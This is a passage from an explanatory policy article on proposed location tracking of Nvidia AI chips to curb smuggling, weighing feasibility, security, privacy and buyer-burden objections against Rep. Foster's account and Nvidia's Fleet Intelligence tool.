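Some critics think tracking on that scale is impossible. Tech Policy Press argues that it would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation, because chips sit inside servers that may have several layers of owners and operators. The Semiconductor Industry Association has similar doubts.

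The evidence that Nvidia privately disagrees comes from Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act. He described his talks with Nvidia representatives in an MIT Technology Review article published on November 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) repeats his summary of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The claim therefore depends on Foster's account, and he wants the bill to pass.

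Nvidia's later conduct supports him. Within three weeks, the company announced that it would require overseas neoclouds to use its location tool. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described the wider package as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. But running a tool with willing customers is easier than detecting chips whose owners are trying to hide them, and Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. The bill's strictest option would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

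Other critics fear that tracking would create security holes. Opponents have compared it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for American police to read messages. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that verifying a chip's location does not involve decrypting anything. That answers the comparison, but any software that runs in many data centers still gives hackers another target. Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence open source, so outsiders can at least look for flaws.

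The same group says fears of surveillance are unfounded because companies, not the government, would hold the location data. The companies would notify officials only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would protect honest customers' privacy, but sellers would have to judge whether their own customers look suspicious. Tobacco companies had a similar conflict of interest when they ran their own tracing system.

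The third objection is that foreign buyers may distrust chips that report to an American company and prefer ones that don't. Some of the burden already falls on legitimate buyers. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, said that customers who had passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried that the new license rules could vilify a whole region. He was more positive about the tracking tool, which is free, and said his company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval.

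IAPS has argued that if buyers accept tracking, governments could ease export controls in return, because officials who can verify where chips are have less need to restrict sales to whole countries. So far, buyers in Southeast Asia have faced tracking requirements without getting easier access to chips. In November 2026, neoclouds there learned that they would have to use Nvidia's tracking tool. That same month, BIS added license requirements for five countries, with no exemption for buyers that accept tracking.
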